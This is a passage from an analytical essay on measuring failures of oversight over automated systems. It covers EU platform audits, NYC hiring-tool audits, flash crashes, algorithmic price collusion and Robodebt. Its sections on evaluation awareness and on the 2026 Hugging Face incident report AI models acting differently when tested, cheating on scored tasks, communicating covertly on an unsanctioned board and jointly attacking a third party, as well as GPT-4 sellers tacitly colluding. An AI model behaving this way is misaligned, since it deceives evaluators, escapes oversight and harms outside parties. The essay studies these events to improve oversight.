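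The practice came from an industry group to which most of the auditors belong. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, the group advised its members to refrain in many cases from giving an opinion on anything under investigation, and the unstated reason was probably fear of liability if the Commission later disagreed. FTI Consulting, which audited X, ignored this advice and reached conclusions on obligations that the Commission was investigating. The 53 disclaimers therefore show mainly that auditors were cautious. They also give no early warning, because they concern matters that a regulator was already investigating.

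The other 57 cases are closer to lost understanding. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the processes and systems that produced its transparency figures, and the systems were too complex for its auditor to devise another way of checking the figures. LinkedIn's engineers may have understood the systems well, and poor record-keeping is common and fixable. But until the company fixes it, nobody outside can tell whether its figures are right. Zalando's audit result was worse for the company but better for the public, because its auditors could check at least some of the figures. They applied Zalando's own methods to its internal data, got different numbers from the ones it had published, and concluded that the published ones were wrong.

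### How much did auditors learn about recommender systems?

Even a positive audit opinion on the software that ranks posts and videos can rest on very little evidence. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and let users change them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked these duties in the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

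EY inspected YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced them, but it didn't report by how much. At Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the options existed and were easy to find. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not determine whether the options had worked throughout the period, because it could not get enough evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to the system.

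TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues had only the public versions of four reports, so the auditors may have done more than they disclosed. Still, anyone who counted negative opinions would have rated TikTok lower because its auditor was more open about the limits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute similarly found that the value of the first recommender audits depended on which firm did the work and how it defined the key terms.

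In a broader disclaimer, EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. In its Facebook audit, EY let the company interpret ambiguous terms in the law. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's option without profiling did not stay switched on, but EY did not mention this as a problem.

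A year later the results looked much better. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second round, in which 23 services published reports. The share of negative opinions on the various recommender duties fell from between 13% and 25% in the first round to zero. KPMG was one of the auditors whose work it was summarising, but it still reported that many platforms gave too little detail on how they weighted different parameters.

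In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). This doesn't show that the auditors were wrong, because the recommender duties concern explaining the feed and letting users adjust it. Separate duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks" cover whether a feed harms people, and auditors reached no opinion on those for 17% to 18% of services in the second round. A service can therefore receive positive opinions on all its recommender duties while its auditor reaches no opinion on whether the feed harms users.

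Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users, vary their behaviour and record what the system shows them. Auditors would then depend less on companies' own explanations, which can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

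### When nobody carries out an audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and first applied in 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires.

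The other employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such tool, and the law gives employers considerable discretion over whether their tools are covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer had nothing to audit or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The same discretion may have made the published audits look better than they should. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If employers with worse ratios decided that the law didn't cover them, their results would be missing. The published audits are also hard to compare because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the law largely lets auditors decide how to access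 a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The city's enforcement agency might have resolved some of this uncertainty, but it missed most of the possible breaches that another auditor found. New York's State Comptroller examined the agency's work in December 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff identified 17 possible breaches and the agency had identified one. If all 17 were real, the agency caught about 6% of them, roughly the same rate as the tired programmers in Anthropic's planted-error experiment. The agency has since promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144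 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Governments also have trouble listing their own systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found 433 AI systems at 70 organisations. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. Since 167 were still experimental, some of these gaps may be temporary. But the Court found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, which would hide the riskier ones.

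The Comptroller reported in 2023 that New York City lacked an effective framework for governing AI (City & State, 2023). A further state audit three years later highlighted the city's reliance on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied by pointing to a record number of documented tools (City & State, 2026), which could mean that agencies had become more open or that they were using more AI.

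The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a regular series of audits of the companies that build the largest AI models. In it, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour by an unknown amount, because the 2025 edition revised its questions and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A low score means that outsiders have little information about a model, though its developer may still understand it well. Training data and what happens after release were two of the areas where the researchers found companies most secretive.

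### Systems that behave differently in a test

Simulated users and planted errors only help if a system responds to them as it would to real ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests than in ordinary driving because engineers had written software to recognise the tests and reduce emissions. Language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since test scenarios often contain artificial details.

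Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by examining the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In an experimental training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI described in September 2025, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found that awareness affects behaviour, with models taking fewer covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, when their reasoning identified the situation as a test.

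A simple model shows what this does to an audit. Suppose an AI system misbehaves at a rate r when it doesn't recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the auditor will measure

measured rate = (1 − a)·r

If r is 10%, the auditor would measure 9.8% when a is 2% and 7.9% when a is 20.6%. The system would appear to have improved by about a fifth, although its behaviour outside tests had not changed. If a reached 90%, the measured rate would be 1%.

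At the levels found in 2025, a model's awareness that it is being tested could therefore distort a result without making it worthless. When Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the model o3 to avoid covert actions, the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. For awareness alone to explain that fall, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests, so the training probably had a real effect. They could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the fall. Nor could they measure awareness fully, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. A rise in recorded awareness is a clear reason for concern, but a fall could just mean that models have stopped writing it down.

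METR, which measures AI capabilities, had a related problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

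A model can exploit a scoring flaw without recognising that it is being tested, so cheating and evaluation awareness are separate problems. Cheating also makes the score a less reliable measure of ability. If evaluators count a cheated task as a failure, they ignore the possibility that the model could have done it honestly, and if they count it as a success, they assume that it could. A regulator who wanted extra safeguards for models above 100 hours could not have told from these results whether this model qualified.

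METR at least showed the uncertainty by reporting both figures, the higher of which is more than 20 times the lower. That ratio is worth tracking from one model to the next. If it keeps growing, evaluators are losing the ability to measure what the systems can do, even if each test still produces a score.

### Why a count of failed audits misleads

A count of failed audits, like an override rate, is ambiguous. It can rise because systems have become worse, or because auditors examined more of them or examined them more closely.

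Wikipedia's results show how unstable such counts can be. In the first round of DSA audits, it was the only service to comply fully with every obligation that applied to it, 77 in all. In the second round, it had the highest share of negative opinions of any service. Wikipedia is unlikely to have gone from best to worst in a year, and the counting method partly explains the change. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every obligation within the article, so a single criticism could count several times.

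X's results improved for an equally poor reason. In the first round, X's auditor, FTI, was the only one to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Among other faults, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected those risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, all the opinions that X did receive on individual obligations in the second round were positive or positive with comments.

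FTI was fallible. Zornetta notes that it judged X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to data, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view. But the negative audit opinions X had received on systemic risk disappeared without any auditor confirming that the company had fixed the faults.

The overall figures can hide such changes. KPMG reports that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79% and the rest were positive with comments. These three categories add up to 100% in each round, so they don't include obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. An auditor who gives no opinion instead of a negative one therefore improves the overall result.

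Two other quantities would be more informative. One is the share of audited obligations that end without an opinion, with the reasons listed separately. In the first DSA round, lack of evidence accounted for 4.4% and investigations for 4.1%. Publishing this share would also make companies' own claims easier to judge. MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles* reports Meta's announcement that an audit had found it fully compliant with over 90% of the provisions evaluated. By Zornetta's figures, Facebook fully complied with 47 of the 52 obligations that EY judged, or 90%, but with only 71% of the 66 that applied.

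The other quantity is the share of findings that a company has repaired by the next audit, which is directly relevant to whether people can still correct a system. An auditor should count a fault as repaired only after checking the repair. For FTI's negative opinions on systemic risk, X would score 100% if every finding that disappeared counted as a repair, but zero if an auditor had to confirm each repair.

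Nobody has published this share for the DSA audits, but repairs appear to have been uneven. Negative opinions on how platforms process reports of illegal content fell from 36% to 14%. Negative opinions on whether platforms promptly tell people what they decided and how to challenge it rose from 15% to 43%, or nine of 21 platforms. Even if all four newcomers were among the nine, five platforms from the first round received a negative opinion, compared with two or three the year before. KPMG found little evidence that platforms' short-term corrections would last.

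Both quantities can be manipulated too. An auditor can avoid a disclaimer by asking an easier question, much as EY did when it checked that Facebook's options existed. The remedy is for someone else to repeat a random sample of audits, as the Comptroller in effect did with the 32 companies in New York. The quantities are also updated slowly. The first DSA reports appeared in late 2024 and covered a period that began in August 2023, so some faults were over a year old when the public learned of them. Nobody could confirm a repair until the following year's report.

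### What future audits could reveal

The third round of DSA reports began to appear at the end of 2026, so researchers can follow a finding through three audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year running. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has put the audit reports into a searchable library, along with the "implementation reports" in which companies respond to auditors' recommendations. Researchers could use both sets of documents to calculate the share of findings each company has fixed.

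Comparisons of audit results between years would have to use the same obligations, because the audits now cover more. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the third round of audits adds a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. Auditing more duties will probably produce more negative opinions, even if platforms behave no worse.

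American states are adding their own duties. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual AI audits from 2028, so 2029 is the first year an audit could show whether a company had repaired a fault found the year before. California plans a registry of AI auditors. If it also recorded their clients, it would show when a company replaced an auditor that had criticised it, as X did, and could show how concentrated the work is, though a list of names and clients would not reveal what the auditors found. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to Albert, so a weakness in one firm's methods can affect many companies' results.

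The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, which leaves more time to decide what auditors should publish. New audit laws would produce comparable data if they required all auditors to list every obligation on which they gave no opinion, explain why, and say what happened to each fault in the previous report. For tests of AI models, auditors would also need to report the rate of evaluation awareness and a score for each reasonable way of counting cheating.

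## What do unexplained interactions between automated systems show?

An unexplained interaction shows that people have lost track, at least for a while, of what their systems do together. It is weak evidence of steering, because a harmless combination of programs can be as hard to explain as a harmful one. Steering can also occur without this sign. The interaction that comes closest to steering is pricing programs raising margins without any agreement between firms, and it produces no strange event for anyone to investigate.

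### How sensible rules combine badly

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fruit flies. He tracked the prices and worked out the cause. Once a day, one seller's software set its price just below the other's, at 0.9983 times the amount. The other seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Either rule would have been reasonable against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day. The book reached $23.7 million before somebody stepped in.

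Each program responded to the other's output, so the error kept growing. Neither seller could have predicted the result from their own rule. *A new sociology of humans and machines*, a review of research on such systems, argues more generally that you can't deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. Eisen could explain the book's price because only two programs were involved and they acted once a day. In a stock market, thousands of programs read the same prices and react to one another within thousandths of a second.

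### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 900 points in less than five minutes, then recovered most of its losses in the next 15, as Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, recount. Two American regulators investigated, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The account in the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) begins in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index:

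1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the program's rule, which was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades in fractions of a second and rarely holds anything for long, bought many of the first contracts. By about 2:41 they were selling them again.
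3. These firms then passed contracts rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell 1.7% in those few seconds.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to rise.
5. Meanwhile, many firms' systems had paused trading in individual shares because prices were moving so sharply, which left few buyers. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

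The fund's program used volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. Its rule meant that 27,000 contracts of volume would lead it to sell about 2,400 more in the next minute, even though the high-frequency traders had added almost nothing to their holdings. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the fund had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price into account.

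Nanex, a market-data company, disputed that the sale was to blame and argued that floods of price quotes and delays in data feeds set off the crash. As Golub and colleagues summarise its case, the program mostly waited for buyers to accept its asking price, and it made most of its sales after the market had hit bottom. The regulators' own figures partly support this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. But 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes is a very large sale, so the timing doesn't rule out the program as a cause.

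*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined records of individual E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. It concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading immediately, ahead of slower participants. A later version of the paper reports that these firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Their software apparently did the same thing on the day of the crash as on the calm days before it, so a search for a faulty machine might find none.

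The regulators' staff published a preliminary report 12 days after the crash (SEC, 2010). The full report came out on 1 October, 148 days after the crash, but did not settle what caused it. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders mattered on 6 May.

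A shorter disturbance in the market for US government debt, on 15 October 2014, is a clearer case of an unexplained interaction. The price of ten-year bonds jumped and fell back within about 12 minutes, with no obvious news to explain it. The official report, published nine months later and quoted in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, found no "clear, single cause".

In 2010 the five-second trading pause helped stop the fall in E-minis almost five months before regulators could explain the fall. People can therefore correct an event they don't understand if someone has built a way to stop it. By that standard, neither disturbance was steering, because prices recovered within minutes and nobody's goals had changed.

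### Did markets change below human reaction time?

One crash can't show whether markets now behave differently in general. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) tried to measure such a change directly in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. They searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the thousandth of a second, for sudden moves in single stocks. Under their rule, set out in *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013), a price crashed if it ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, a dozen or more per trading day.

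Johnson and colleagues also found that, among events lasting about a second or more, sizes roughly followed a power law, with larger events becoming rarer at a steady rate. The pattern broke down when they included shorter events. Because a person needs about a second to notice a danger and react, the researchers inferred that markets have an all-machine phase at speeds too fast for people to take part. In their model, many programs at these speeds share a few strategies, and prices lurch when many of them act the same way at once.

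The Register (2013) quoted Johnson as saying that the market undergoes "a fundamental and abrupt transition". He measured a boundary between slower and faster events, but it is easy to misread this as a date on which machines took over.

Golub and colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation. They studied 5,140 of the events, from the four months with the most events between 2006 and 2011, and traced 68% to one type of order. American rules protect only the best displayed price on each exchange. This type of order lets a trader who also sends orders to match those best prices trade the rest of a large order immediately on one exchange, at worse and worse prices, even if better offers remain elsewhere. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then immediately recovered. Of the 58 trades in the fall, 57 were marked as this type of order.

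The four months include the autumn of 2008, when Lehman Brothers collapsed. They make up about a fifteenth of the period but contain more than a quarter of the events, so market panic accounts for a good deal of the total.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, found 5,529 events among large American companies in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, one order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. A person could have placed such an order, so Braun and colleagues say their analysis does not corroborate Johnson's conclusions. Their records were accurate only to the second, so they had to assume that trades within each second were evenly spaced. A program can also place a large order. The evidence shows that these events can happen without many machines interacting, but not that machines were uninvolved.

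More recent data also suggest that thin trading is a common cause. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices typically widened before an event, a sign that few orders were available. Traders of any kind can widen this gap by cancelling orders.

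The rise from 526 to 1,461 events is not a clear warning sign, because more than half of it came from a single day. There were 492 events on 28 January 2021, 444 of them in American Airlines, during a short squeeze, in which rising prices force people who have bet against a stock to buy it. Without that day the total is 969, still 84% above the 2014 figure, but the two samples had only 81 stocks in common and the later data were more finely timed.

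Henrichs and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, although trading became almost entirely automated over that time. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new kind of behaviour appears when machines take over. But the events they studied all lasted two seconds or less, so they didn't test Johnson's comparison between faster and slower events. Johnson's count has held up better than his interpretation. His study is still a rare attempt to predict what a loss of human control would look like in data and then check for it.

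### When interaction becomes steering

These price jumps mostly ended within seconds. An interaction is closer to steering when its result lasts and serves the proxy the programs optimise, and when no single participant can end it.

Petrol stations in Germany may be an example. Software that sets pump prices automatically became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed their behaviour, for example by altering prices more often or responding to rivals faster. They then compared margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost.

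Margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but did not rise at adopting stations without local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did.

Better demand forecasting could also raise profits, but it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The increase appeared after about a year, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other. The main weakness is that Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had adopted the software and never saw how it worked, so they could not show that any program had learned to avoid undercutting.

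*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which sellers run by GPT-4 were put into a simulated market and instructed to earn as much as possible in the long run. The sellers had access to past prices and sales but could not send each other messages, and they were not told to cooperate. They soon charged more than would be expected under competition, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more. The models' written plans suggest that they avoided price cuts partly because these might start a price war.

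A simulated market with a couple of sellers is very different from a real one, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the experiment removes the main doubt about the German study, because the researchers knew exactly what each seller had been told.

Profit is the proxy here, and the goal is the low prices that people expect from competition. A station that cuts its price alone may start a price war and end up no better off. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement between firms, but there may be none here. They could still correct the result by changing the law or restricting the software. But higher margins can last for years without anyone having chosen them, which is much closer to steering than a crash that ends before anyone can react.

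### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, and meant to keep each one isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

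Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. The agents soon worked out answers that would have passed, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so nothing the agents could have found would have raised their scores.

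The test score was a proxy for skill, and the agents pursued it long after it had stopped measuring anything useful. They also worked as a group. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval and a deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

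An evaluation of one agent at a time could easily have missed this. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Unlike the traders' programs in 2010, these agents were not all behaving normally, and their interaction magnified existing faults. OpenAI found that training had already rewarded some forms of cheating, and it believes that the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which models had properly learned to work together.

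Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's timeline supports this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes an internal service to fail |
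| 5–8 July | Staff repair the service, which happens to erase the board, and restart the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to their part in the attack |

The failure on 4 July is the most instructive entry. Staff treated it as a security problem and fixed the faults they found, but the people in charge didn't yet understand that agents had been communicating. The tests were running again by 8 July, and the attack began three days later. OpenAI says its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, but the company had not applied it to these tests.

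The explanation that followed has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They also don't know why many of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The stop helped to wind the attack down, and activity fell sharply afterwards.

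Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. The case meets the first two requirements for steering but not the third, because people could stop the agents once they knew about them. Most of that time was spent finding out about the agents.

### Measuring what remains unexplained

A count of strange events is a poor measure, since it rises when markets panic or when companies run more software. A better one fixes a time limit and asks how many events investigators still can't explain when it expires:

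unexplained rate = (anomalies ÷ automated activity) × share still unexplained after the time limit

An anomaly has to meet a definition set in advance, such as a price move of 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. Automated activity could be measured in orders, decisions or hours of agent run time. Nobody appears to publish the rate of anomalies per unit of automated activity, although financial regulators have begun to monitor AI in markets and could calculate it from trading records.

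Golub and colleagues' data give an idea of how the last term behaves. The researchers could not assign 27.5% of their events to either of the two mechanisms they defined. Across the four months, the number of events varied with the state of the market, from 491 to 2,919, but the unassigned share stayed between 21% and 29%. The unassigned share is only a rough stand-in for the real measure, because an event that fits neither mechanism may still have a simple explanation, and the study set no time limit.

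The choice of limit affects which events count as unexplained. The 2010 crash would count at 90 days but not at 180, by which time it had an official explanation. The 2014 disturbance would count at both. The two reports on the Hugging Face attack appeared 44 days after it ended and covered most of it, but according to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its roots in training, could take weeks or months. Because a single limit loses this information, it would be better to publish the share at 30, 90 and 180 days.

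Better reporting can make the rate rise even if nothing has got worse. These invented figures show how:

| | Automated actions | Anomalies recorded | Unexplained after 90 days | Share unexplained | Unexplained per million actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 200 | 40 | 20% | 4 |
| Twice as much activity | 20 million | 400 | 80 | 20% | 4 |
| Better reporting | 10 million | 400 | 60 | 15% | 6 |
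| Weaker understanding | 10 million | 200 | 80 | 40% | 8 |

Dividing by activity removes the effect of growth but not the effect of reporting, which raises the rate from 4 to 6 in this example. The share helps tell the last two rows apart, because it falls when people report more minor events that are easy to explain and rises when they understand less. But the share also rises if better reporting mostly uncovers obscure events. An organisation could check for this by using the same narrow definition of an anomaly and the same automatic detection every year.

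Somebody also has to decide what counts as an explanation. The regulators thought they had explained the 2010 crash, but Nanex disagreed. A company that investigates itself has a reason to close cases early and get back to work. One remedy, borrowed from planted errors, is to stage harmless anomalies whose cause is known and record how often investigators find it.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Like the five-second pause in 2010, this stops the activity before anyone has to explain it. The rule works only where something sets off an alert and stopping is acceptable.

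An alarm for unexplained events would have missed the German petrol stations, because their prices moved smoothly and each change looked like an ordinary business decision. To find the stations' higher margins, researchers had to compare pump prices with wholesale costs over several years, in towns where every station used the software and in towns where only some did. An unexplained event also may not serve any proxy. The two booksellers' runaway prices would have been an example if Eisen had been unable to work out the rules that produced them.

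## Which signs came first in past failures?

In two of three well-documented public failures, the first sign was that insiders found serious faults. Officials and engineers found them in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon system before either was in full use. In the third, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, parents and their lawyer raised the alarm years before any regulator examined the risk-scoring software. Nobody seems to have kept an override rate for any of the three. Each problem lasted at least two years after someone clearly described it to the institution responsible, mainly because people there ignored or hid the warnings.

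### How Robodebt created a debt

Australia's welfare agency works out many benefits one fortnight at a time, from the earnings people report for that fortnight. The tax office holds a total for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two in five steps, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission explains in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026):

1. Take the person's income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights.
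3. Compare each fortnight's share with what the person reported at the time.
4. If the share is higher, invite the person to prove that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person doesn't, demand repayment.

Suppose Anna earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. The benefit is $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 before it falls, and then lose 50 cents for each extra dollar. (The real rules had more steps.)

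| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Her pay after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due if she had earned the average | Not claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Anna reported her earnings truthfully and owes nothing. The calculation gives her a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850, and a 10% penalty would bring it to $6,435.

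Averaging is accurate for someone with the same pay all year. Peter Whiteford, the Royal Commission's expert, noted in Austaxpolicy that it works badly for casual workers, and for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The department often averaged over the employment dates the employer had recorded, according to passages collected in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. But those dates didn't always match the period worked. With accurate dates, Anna's pay would have stayed in the first half of the year and she would have had no debt.

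Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other supporting evidence. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files for each year, examining each one, and could ask employers for details. Robodebt was meant to process some 867,000 discrepancies from three years with as little human involvement as possible, and recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier.

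The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. Most of this chronology comes from the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | Human Services staff propose averaging tax-office income to raise debts |
| By December 2014 | Human Services finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from manual calculations; a Social Services lawyer advises that averaging may not comply with the law |
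| 25 March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme from a proposal that doesn't mention averaging |
| May–June 2015 | In a pilot, about 60% of recipients don't respond |
| 1 July 2015 | Staff start to raise averaged debts on a large scale |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reports her concerns |
| 11 July 2016 | The online system goes live |
| December 2016 | Public criticism builds |
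| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman finds the system consistent with the law |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone |

The 95% figure measures the proxy gap before launch. It doesn't show how large the differences were or how many went against the recipient. But the department planned to demand money based on this calculation, so it had good reason to find out. The pilot gave it another chance to do so. The Royal Commission concluded that, if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60% of reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it.

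Managers were watching different proxies, the number of reviews completed and the money saved. By those measures the scheme was doing well throughout 2016. Briefings to the minister left out what staff had reported.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 finding was worse than no audit, because the department had paused the online system and then resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that a Human Services official had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. The audit failures described earlier leave some trace, such as a disclaimer or a missing report, but an audit that succeeds because officials deceived the auditor leaves none.

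In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) recounts. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### What the Dutch risk score selected for

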